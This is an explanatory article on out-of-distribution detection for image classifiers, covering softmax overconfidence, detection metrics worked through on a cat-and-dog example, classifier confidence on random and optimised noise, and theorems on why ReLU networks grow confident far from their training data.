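# Out-of-distribution detection, and why neural networks label pure noise with high confidence

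## What does it mean for an input to be out-of-distribution, and how is a detector scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to recognise when a machine-learning model in use receives an input that differs from its training data. A system that detects such an input can withhold the model's answer or refer the case to a person. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and a very small one is enough to show the problem.

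Suppose a classifier has two labels, "cat" and "dog", and a user uploads a photograph of an aeroplane. The correct answer is "neither", but the classifier cannot give that answer. Its last step always divides a total probability of 1 between its labels, so lowering the probability of "dog" raises the probability of "cat". This design assumes that the classes in the training data are the only classes that exist, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes.

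### From a picture to a confidence

A neural network turns the pixels of an image, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called features, which are the activations in the layer just before the class scores. Each class's raw score, called its logit, is a weighted sum of these features. In a simplified network with only two features, the first might respond to pointed shapes and the second to long muzzles. (Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and few have such clear meanings.) The cat logit could be twice the first feature minus the second, and the dog logit twice the second minus the first. If a photograph of a cat produces features of 3 and 2, its logits are 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog".

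The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Here e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ is about 2.7, so "cat" gets 54.6 / 57.3, or 95%, and "dog" gets the other 5%. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

The aeroplane's wing tips and tail fin set off the first feature weakly and the second not at all, giving features of 1 and 0 and logits of 2 and −1. Softmax gives "cat" 7.4 / 7.8, which is 95% again. The two pictures produced quite different features and logits, but softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 3 in both cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe this failure in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, noting that an aeroplane can get a confident label if it happens to have features that separate cats from dogs, although it looks like neither.

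Softmax confidence can never drop below 50% with two labels, or below 10% with ten, whatever the picture. It also climbs steeply as the gap between logits grows, because softmax uses an exponential. With our two logits, a gap of 1 gives 73% confidence and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made this point about the exponential in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, where they reported that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

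### What "unlike the training data" can mean

Researchers treat a training set as a sample from a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that same distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

Sources can differ in what they depict or in how they depict it. Semantic shift introduces classes the model never learned, such as the aeroplane. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but leaves their correct labels valid, as with cartoon cats or dogs in fog. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), describes covariate shift as a change in only the distribution of inputs, P(X), and semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, P(Y), that also changes P(X) because new classes bring new images.

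OOD inputs are also classed as near, if they closely resemble the training data, or far, if they plainly do not. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) sorted their test sets this way in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering about forty detection methods. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, the near group holds photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, and the far group holds digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand varied classes, they found no clear ordering by meaning, so they grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard for current detectors", so detectors' lower scores there are to be expected.

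The definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) is not settled. Zhang and colleagues could find no formal definition in earlier work, so they proposed their own. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the other has practically none. By this definition, pictures of cars are OOD relative to a dataset of animals. Read literally, the definition also covers pictures of dogs blurred far beyond anything in the training set, but Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because its correct label is still on the list. Valdenegro-Toro, by contrast, counts dogs as OOD if their breed is missing from the training photographs.

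Yang and colleagues trace disagreements like this one to the word "distribution". In most image classification, it refers to the labels, because users want a classifier to work despite fog and odd camera angles. In medical imaging, or for a game-playing program not designed to transfer to other games, it may refer to the inputs, in which case any departure from training conditions is a reason to refuse. The disagreement was still unresolved in 2026, when *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* described covariate shifts as a continuum, from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no agreed point at which a model should stop making predictions.

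Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show how hard it is to choose the point at which shifted inputs become OOD. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. It is unclear whether the images at factor 2 are OOD, because they look different but the classifier still gets four in five right. At factor 4, some pictures are so washed out that "dog" may no longer be the correct label, in which case the change is no longer just covariate shift. One could call a set of images OOD once accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition is unambiguous, as Guérin and colleagues say, but it makes the property depend on the model, and it applies to sets of images, while a detector has to judge one image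 at a time.

Nothing about an image alone makes it OOD. Claiming that a method "detects OOD inputs" is incomplete without specifying the training set, the source of the other inputs, and which differences between the two the model should have been able to handle.

### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector computes a number for each input, called the detector score, and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the detector accepts an input if its score reaches the threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. Some papers reverse the scale. The simplest score is the confidence itself, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline.

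Here are ten invented inputs to the cat-and-dog classifier, in order of score:

| Input | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | in-distribution | 0.99 |
| Labrador | in-distribution | 0.97 |
| Aeroplane | OOD | 0.95 |
| Black cat | in-distribution | 0.94 |
| Terrier | in-distribution | 0.90 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.80 |
| Teapot | OOD | 0.70 |
| Handwritten 7 | OOD | 0.65 |
| Cat behind a curtain | in-distribution | 0.60 |
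| Brick wall | OOD | 0.55 |

A threshold of 0.85 would let through four of the five animals and one of the five intruders. These counts change with the threshold, so researchers usually use a measure that does not depend on it, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

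We can compute the AUROC by hand by comparing every in-distribution input with every OOD input, which makes 25 pairs. The tabby and the Labrador each outscore all five OOD inputs. The black cat and the terrier each outscore all but the aeroplane. The cat behind the curtain outscores only the brick wall. The in-distribution input therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 19 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 76%.

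FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at a single threshold instead. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. With only five animals, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60 to include the cat behind the curtain. That threshold also accepts four of the five intruders, giving an FPR95 of 80%.

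If the low-scoring cat had scored 0.85, AUROC would have risen to 88% (22 wins out of 25) and FPR95 would have fallen from 80% to 20%. A detector can also look respectable on one measure and poor on the other in real experiments. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tested the confidence baseline on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, with random noise as the OOD input. AUROC was 84.3%, but FPR95 was 99.2%. Most photographs scored higher than the noise, but almost all of the noise scored higher than the least confident 5% of photographs, so a threshold low enough to accept 95% of photographs also accepted almost all of the noise.

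Readers who compare figures across papers should also check which inputs count as positive, because the choice changes the false positive rate, though not AUROC. In the definition above, the positives are the in-distribution inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) makes the OOD inputs positive, so its false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detector catches a set percentage of the OOD ones. In the toy list, catching all five OOD inputs means flagging everything up to the aeroplane's 0.95, which includes three of the five animals. That gives a false positive rate of 60%, compared with 80% under the earlier definition. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found both conventions in the literature. *OpenOOD* (2022) treated in-distribution inputs as positive, but the benchmark's later version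 treats OOD inputs as positive.

Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs flags the other 5%. If one input in a thousand is OOD, even a detector that catches every OOD input at this threshold will raise about fifty false alarms for each one it catches.

### Calibration, adversarial examples and outliers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (2022) gives the standard example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of which should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) measures miscalibration as the expected gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration is largely separate from how well a model works as a detector, because a detector needs only the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would leave AUROC at 76%,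 although the halved numbers would be worthless as probabilities of being right. Yang and colleagues also note that calibration concerns in-distribution data only, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still give aeroplanes 95%. No confidence it could give an aeroplane would be calibrated. Both of its labels are wrong, so the right figure would be zero, but softmax with two labels cannot give the top label less than 50%.

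An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model fail. An altered photo of a cat still looks like a cat, and "cat" is still the correct label, so Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples under covariate shift. Guérin and colleagues found several papers that tested detectors on adversarial examples, but they put these inputs in a separate category because of the malicious intent. The distinction is also useful in practice, because an attacker can search for a change that defeats a particular model, whereas a fox wanders into the frame by chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial examples to a separate paper.

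Outlier detection is much older than OOD detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that appears to deviate markedly from the other members of its sample. The statistician has the whole dataset and looks for unusual observations in it, without separating training data from data met in use. A hairless cat may be an outlier in an album of cats and dogs and still be in-distribution, because it came from the same source as the rest. Conversely, a folder of a thousand similar aeroplane photographs may contain no outliers, even though every picture in it is OOD for our classifier.

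### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel studied two tasks. The first is to predict whether a classifier's answer to an input is wrong, and the second is to predict whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. They used the same score, the maximum softmax probability, and the same measures for both tasks, but reported the results separately. The tasks differ formally only in which inputs the score has to separate from the rest. *Average of Pruning* (2023), which also evaluates both tasks, counts misclassified inputs as the negatives in the first and OOD inputs as the negatives in the second.

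Detecting unfamiliar inputs is nevertheless a different task from detecting the classifier's errors. A terrier labeled "cat" is an error on an in-distribution input, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs should let it through. The classifier can also be right about an input from another source, as when it labels a cartoon dog "dog". Both tasks require flagging inputs with semantic shift, because every label the classifier could give them is wrong, but error detection must also catch mistakes on familiar inputs.

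A score can also do well at one task and less well at the other. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments with handwritten digits, confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 97%, but separated the digits from images of printed letters with an AUROC of only 85%. The same happens in the toy list if the classifier mistakes the cat behind the curtain for a dog and gets the other four animals right. Its one error then has the lowest score of the five, so confidence finds errors with an AUROC of 100%, but the AUROC for intruders is still 76%. Guérin and colleagues argue that finding errors is the task that matters for safety, and that results on finding intruders can mislead.

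## What do classifiers say when they are shown pure noise?

An image of pure noise has no correct label, so a classifier's confidence should ideally be as low as softmax allows, which is 10% with ten classes. In 2014, two groups of researchers reported confidences above 90%, but they used different kinds of noise, and later accounts often confuse the two.

Researchers make random noise by sampling pixel values without reference to the model, for example by drawing each one from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. They make optimised noise by altering an image step by step to raise the model's confidence. Both can look equally meaningless to a person. High average confidence on random noise shows how the network responds to typical meaningless images, whereas high confidence on optimised noise shows only that such an image exists and that a search can find it.

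### The first measurements on random noise

In an appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested "rubbish class" examples, meaning inputs that a person would put in none of the categories. They fed 10,000 images drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. The error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence on mistakes was 92.8%. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 93.4% on 1,000 noise images, with an average confidence on mistakes of 84.4%.

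Goodfellow and colleagues counted an error only if the network gave some class a probability above 0.5, so the error rate can be below 100% even though every label is wrong for noise. If the network labels an image "5" with 40% confidence, that image does not count as an error and is left out of the average confidence. The average therefore could not have been below 50%. Leaving these images out makes little difference because there were so few. Even if they all had the minimum confidence of 10%, the average over all the noise images would still be 91% for MNIST and 79% for CIFAR-10.

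The problem also affected softmax regression, a shallow model that computes the logits directly from the pixels. Its error rate on the MNIST noise was 59.8%, with an average confidence of 70.8% on mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues also replaced the softmax in their MNIST network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so that the network could reject all ten, but this lowered the error rate only to 68%. A radial basis function network, whose response fades as an input moves away from learned points, made no errors.

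Two years later, Hendrycks and Gimpel got similar confidences from different networks. They used a small fully connected network for MNIST and a wide residual network, a much deeper design, for the CIFAR datasets. Their averages include every noise image, and they also measured how well confidence separated the noise from real test images:

| Training set | Noise | Mean confidence on noise | AUROC |
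|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | uniform | 83% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 77% | 88% |

### High confidence does not make noise undetectable

A confidence of 77% is far too high for noise, but confidence still separated the same noise from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 97%, because detection depends only on whether photographs score higher than noise. If every photograph got 99% and every noise image got 91%, a threshold of 95% would separate them perfectly, even though 91% would be absurd as the probability that a noise image's label is correct.

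AUROC depends on a classifier's confidence on photographs as well as on noise. In the two CIFAR rows, mean confidence on noise was the same, but AUROC was nine points lower for CIFAR-100, probably because a classifier with a hundred classes is less sure of its photographs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained their own networks on both datasets and found a mean confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test photographs and 75% on CIFAR-100 ones. A noise image with 77% confidence would therefore be easier to distinguish by confidence from the CIFAR-10 photographs than from the CIFAR-100 ones.

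The contrast is starker at a strict threshold. For the CIFAR-100 network mentioned in the previous section, Liang and colleagues found that a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of photographs also accepted 99.2% of Gaussian noise images. When they trained a network with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the same kind of noise, it accepted 0.3% of the noise images.

### The recipe for the noise

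"Random noise" can refer to quite different images. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and Goodfellow and colleagues used this scale for MNIST. They drew their noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which puts half of its values below 0 and about a sixth above 1, so roughly two thirds of the values fell outside the range possible in a digit image. Liang and colleagues used a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clipped values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. About 31% of the values become exactly 0 and another 31% exactly 1, which produces a speckle of saturated colours. Uniform noise, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, needs no clipping and has less contrast.

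In all of these recipes, each pixel is independent of its neighbours, which is never true of photographs. To get noise with more large-scale structure, Hein and colleagues made half of their images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing uniform noise. They then blurred all the images and stretched the contrast back to the full range, which produced soft blotches instead of static. On this smoothed noise, ordinary networks trained on MNIST had a mean confidence of 46%, compared with 72% for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 83% for CIFAR-10 and 61% for CIFAR-100.

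The MNIST figure is about half of the 91% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported. Smoothing may partly explain the gap, but the networks also differed. Hein and colleagues used a convolutional network and trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence.

Another of their experiments shows the effect of the recipe more clearly because the networks stay the same. They multiplied each uniform noise image by the smallest factor that raised the network's confidence to 99.9%, then clipped the image back to the valid range. For MNIST, the median factor was only 1.5, and confidence was still above 95% on 98.7% of the clipped images. The same network averaged 46% confidence on smoothed noise.

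For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1, and the network's confidence was above 95% on 99.9% of the clipped images. Multiplying by 8.1 pushes every value above about 0.12 past the upper limit, so clipping leaves about 88% of the colour values at their maximum and the picture is nearly white with dark specks. These images are not purely random, because Hein and colleagues chose each factor by checking the network's confidence, but they optimised only one number per image.

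The recipe also affects how well confidence works as a detector. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* compared Gaussian noise with Rademacher noise, in which every value is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. These are the AUROCs for ordinarily trained networks, with confidence as the detector score:

| Training set | Gaussian noise | Rademacher noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 79.9% |
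| CIFAR-100 | 64.7% | 79.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs) | 33.7% | 62.0% |
| Places365 (365 types of scene) | 72.2% | 47.7% |

Gaussian noise was easier to detect than Rademacher noise for two training sets and harder for the other two. The Tiny ImageNet network's AUROC of 33.7% is worse than chance, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen noise image higher confidence than a randomly chosen photograph about two times in three. A good result on one kind of noise is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another kind, or on the same kind with another training set.

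Training also affects how confident a network is on noise. *On Mixup Training* (2019) took networks trained on STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs, and tested them on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. Some of the networks had been trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. These were noticeably less confident on the noise than networks with ordinary training, with almost no overlap between the two sets of scores. They were also clearly better at detecting the noise than the other networks in the comparison.

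### Which labels noise gets

A network usually gives most noise images one of a few labels. In the MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, 45.3% of the errors were labelled 5 and none were labelled 8. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were labelled frog, and none were labelled aeroplane, car, horse, ship or truck. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) found that, also on CIFAR-10, nearly all random noise was labelled "bird". The label stayed the same after retraining from different starting weights and with other architectures. The network did not add a larger constant to the bird logit than to the others, so the constants do not explain the result.

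*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports the same bunching on ImageNet. It tested four networks on 1,000 Gaussian noise images with the mean and variance of ImageNet photographs. BN-Inception labelled 99.3% of them "chain mail", VGG16 labelled 98.9% "doormat", DenseNet121 labelled 93.6% "prayer rug" and ResNet50 labelled 78.8% "window screen". The paper suggests that networks default to classes made up of simple shapes, such as grids and squares, when an image has no other content. This is plausible for doormats and window screens, but it does not obviously explain the bird labels.

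These percentages count images and don't measure confidence. With a thousand classes, a label can rank first with a probability of only 1%. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, gave 100 random noise images to Inception-v4, another ImageNet classifier. The label with the highest average probability was "kite", at 8.4%, and the top five labels together averaged 19.6%. An even spread over the thousand classes would give each label 0.1%, so the network clearly favored some labels, but 8.4% is still low confidence.

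The Inception-v4 result shows that not every network confidently labels every kind of noise as a familiar object, although people often retell the early results as if they all did. The early results also come from old networks, and there seems to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how confident current image classifiers are on plain random noise. Recent papers have studied optimised images instead.

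### Noise optimised to raise confidence

Hein and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on the same networks. To optimise the noise, they started from their smoothed noise images and changed each pixel value by at most 0.3, over 200 small steps. At each step, they computed the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the confidence, and moved the pixels in the direction that raised it. Mean confidence rose from between 46% and 83% on the original noise to 100% for all four training sets. The AUROC of a detector based on confidence fell to 3.5% or less, compared with 50% for random guessing, because nearly every optimised noise image got a higher confidence than nearly every photograph.

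Goodfellow and colleagues used only one gradient step to move Gaussian noise towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The chosen class then got a probability of at least 50% in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes. The step always worked for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, used 100 steps and reached 100% confidence for every class of MNIST and CIFAR-10, even on networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

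The best-known images of this kind come from the other 2014 paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's outputs but not its gradients. It starts with images of uniform random noise and keeps the best image found so far for each class. In each round, it picks an image, changes some of its pixels at random and runs the result through the network. If the new image gets a higher probability for any class than that class's current best, it replaces that image.

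On MNIST, this produced static that the network classified as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence, in fewer than 50 generations. ImageNet was much harder. Nguyen and colleagues used AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and after 20,000 generations the median confidence across the thousand classes was only 21.59%, though 45 classes reached 99% or more. The ImageNet search was long and failed to reach high confidence for most classes, but the paper's abstract may have encouraged the idea that any static would do. It gives the example of a network labelling white noise static a lion with certainty.

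Nguyen and colleagues had more success on ImageNet with patterned images than with noise. They evolved small formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated shapes. The median confidence for these images was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. People could not recognise the objects without being told the label, but many of the images had some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

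The low median for static raised the possibility that networks trained on large, varied datasets are harder to fool in this way. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment with AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The latter is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The original search allowed about 8,000 tries per class, and Gupta and colleagues also ran one with 50,000. They then added a simpler method of their own, which starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if it raises the probability of the target class. This method also had 50,000 tries. The median confidences were:

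| Classifier | Static, 8,000 tries | Static, 50,000 tries | From a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

The original 21.59% therefore reflected the length of the search more than any resistance in AlexNet. The search changed fewer than 4% of the pixels in the images that started out black. ViT-B/16, the newest of the three architectures, was the easiest to fool. These results don't show how confident ViT-B/16 would be on random noise, because the table gives only the confidences at the end of each search.

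### Traces of the object in optimised noise

Optimised static may also contain more of the target object than it seems to. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) showed people eight static images that networks classify as objects such as a robin or a centipede. Participants saw a label and five photographs of that object, then had to pick the matching static image. They beat the 12.5% expected from guessing on all eight images. On very close inspection, many of the images have a small "object" near the centre, which plain random noise would have only by accident.

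In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) started with photographs instead of noise and altered each one by at least a set distance while keeping the network's prediction correct. The altered CIFAR-10 photographs look like colour noise, but the network still gave them their original labels with about 100% confidence. A second network, not used to make the images, correctly classified 48.5% of the most heavily altered ones, compared with only about 15% of photographs with the same amount of random noise added, because the optimised images had kept some of the original structure.

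Borji then set three detectors to flag 5% of ordinary photographs and tested them on the altered images. Two of the detectors, one based on confidence and one on energy, a score computed from all the logits, flagged none of the altered images. The third measured how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and it flagged all of them. However, an attacker who takes the third detector into account can make images that evade it and still get the same label from the network.

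## Why are networks confident far from their training data?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to give the correct labels of the training images high probability. The quantity it minimises, called the loss, depends only on those images, so ordinary training never penalises confidence on other inputs. The network's output on those inputs depends on how the boundaries it learned between the known classes happen to extend beyond the training data.

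A classifier that tells cats from dogs by muzzle length alone is enough to show this. Suppose its training set has cats with muzzles of 2 to 4 cm and dogs with muzzles of 6 to 10 cm. The network has two hidden units. The first outputs how many centimetres the muzzle is above 4 cm, or 0 if it is shorter. The second outputs how many centimetres the muzzle is below 6 cm, or 0 if it is longer. The dog logit minus the cat logit equals the first output minus the second.

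A 7 cm muzzle gives a gap of 3 and 95% confidence in "dog", and a 10 cm muzzle gives a gap of 6 and 99.8% confidence. A crocodile with a 40 cm snout gives a gap of 36, which puts the confidence in "dog" within a quadrillionth of 100%. The training set contained nothing like a crocodile, but this doesn't lower the confidence, because the logits only measure which side of the boundary an input is on and how far it is from the boundary.

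As *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes, a network learns boundaries where the training data require them. Nothing in training leads it to add more beyond the edge of the data, so the outermost regions extend forever, and the network applies the same operation there as it does to familiar inputs.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

The hidden units in the muzzle example are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output 0 otherwise. A network built from them is piecewise linear, meaning that input space divides into regions within which every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The muzzle classifier has three such regions: below 4 cm, from 4 to 6 cm, and above 6 cm. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ combinations of units switched on and off, so the number of regions is finite, though it can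 be enormous.

Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying almost any input to such a network by a large enough factor brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and the usual kinds of pooling.

The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α, which for an image means making it brighter and brighter. The points αx form a ray from the origin, which is the all-black image. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back, because the stretch in between would also have to lie inside the region. Since there are finitely many regions and the ray visits each at most once, it must enter a last one and stay there.

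In this last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the class's list of weights in that region and aₖ is its constant. The gap between the top class k and another class j is

α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ).

The first term grows in proportion to α, while the second stays fixed and soon becomes negligible by comparison. Softmax confidence equals 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the other classes), so it tends to 1 as all the gaps grow.

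With two classes and a gap of 0.2α, the numbers are:

| Scale α | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The word "almost" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the fastest-growing logit. The theorem also assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues consider a violation of this assumption hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless the network's output is constant. The output could be constant in a region where every unit of some layer is switched off. The input then doesn't affect the logits, so confidence doesn't change.

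Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, but here the overconfidence returns at larger scales. With a constant of 10, confidence in the two-class example falls to 73% at a scale of 50 but returns to 99.995% at a scale of 500.

A network's output can also grow without limit when its activation function lacks ReLU's straight pieces. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that also flattens out on one side and rises on the other. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 GELU units to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. Of these units, 34 rose to the right and 30 to the left, so the output grew roughly in a straight line on both sides. At x = 200 it was about 1,100, whereas the correct answer is 40,000. Across a range of network sizes, the outputs of 14 of 15 trained networks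 grew without limit in both directions. These networks predicted numbers, not classes, but logits that grow in the same way would push softmax towards certainty.

### How far is far?

The theorem gives no distance at which confidence becomes high, because that depends on where the ray crosses its last boundary and how fast the gap grows afterwards. In the scaling test described in the previous section, Hein and colleagues could always scale the input until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor required was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

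Images, however, cannot be arbitrarily bright. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image can be scaled up by at most 1 divided by its highest pixel value. In uniform noise with hundreds of pixels, the highest value is already almost exactly 1, so the image can barely be scaled up. The theorem needs an unlimited input space, so Hein and colleagues say it does not directly apply to images.

Clipping the scaled noise to the permitted pixel range produces a valid image but moves it off the original ray. Almost all of the clipped images still received high confidence, but the theorem does not predict this because none of them is far away in the sense it requires.

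The same is true of much of the noise in the early experiments. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an all-white image, the farthest valid image from the origin, lies at a distance of √784 = 28. The Gaussian noise that Goodfellow and colleagues used, with a variance of 1, lies at about the same distance. Uniform noise lies at about 16, and multiplying it by 1.5 moves it only to about 24. The MNIST network therefore reached 99.9% confidence on typical noise that was closer to the origin than an all-white image. The eventual growth of the logits may have contributed, but something about the network's response to noise already produced high confidence at ordinary distances.

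The theorem applies more directly to other kinds of data. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) uses it to analyse ReLU classifiers that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a point in time. Time has no upper limit, and in the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, predictions had settled into their long-run behaviour within a few years after the observed time points.

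### A classifier that loses confidence with distance

Radial basis function (RBF) networks do the opposite. An RBF network stores a set of reference points, and each one contributes to the logits by an amount that fades with distance from it. In the version that Hein and colleagues analysed, the reference points are the training inputs xᵢ, and the logit of class k is

Σᵢ wₖᵢ e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where wₖᵢ is a learned weight and γ sets how quickly the contributions fade. Far from all the training inputs, every term is close to 0. All the logits are then nearly equal, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

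Their second theorem states how far is enough. Let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if the squared distance to the nearest training input is at least

(1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this distance is about 2.6. Beyond it, all ten probabilities lie between 9% and 11%. Raising A to 10,000 increases the distance only to 3.4, because the exponential decays so fast.

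A network can therefore use softmax and train on a fixed list of classes without being highly confident far from its training data. Its confidence there depends on what its logits measure. A ReLU network's logits depend on where an input lies relative to boundaries, while the RBF network's logits depend on how close the input is to known examples, which would explain why the RBF network in the previous section made no errors on noise. Hein and colleagues called getting a similar guarantee for standard neural networks a very important open problem, and later researchers have tried to do so by changing the architecture or the training.

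### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

Confidence usually detects OOD inputs much better than chance, so boundaries that continue for ever can't be the whole explanation. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, collected AUROCs of 75% to 99% for confidence across datasets and architectures, and found that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points.

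They argue that low-dimensional examples, like the muzzle classifier, give the wrong intuition. With one or two inputs, the obvious way to create something unfamiliar is to make a number larger. But a strange photograph has the same range of pixel values as an ordinary one, and differs in its patterns. A deep network's many layers filter those patterns, keeping the ones that separate the known classes and discarding most of the rest. Unfamiliar images tend to contain fewer of the patterns the network keeps, so their features are weaker, and the features that do appear come in unusual combinations.

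Pearce and colleagues summarise both effects in a simplified formula. Let s be the strength of the features, meaning the length of the feature vector, and let c be the cosine of the angle between this vector and the closest class's weights, so that c = 1 is a perfect match. If the K classes are evenly spread out and none of the others matches better than any other, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) e^(−s(c + 1/(K − 1)))).

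With ten classes, strong features that match a class well (s = 10, c = 1) give a confidence of 99.99%. Reducing the strength to 3 lowers confidence to 76%, and also reducing the match to 0.5 lowers it to 41%. But reducing only the match (s = 10, c = 0.5) still leaves confidence at 98%, so an unfamiliar image that produces strong features can get a confident label even if those features fit no class well.

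To test the filtering idea on a whole input space, researchers shrank MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had features resembling the digit the network assigned to them. So the network's most confident mistakes on noise were not arbitrary, at least in this small setting.

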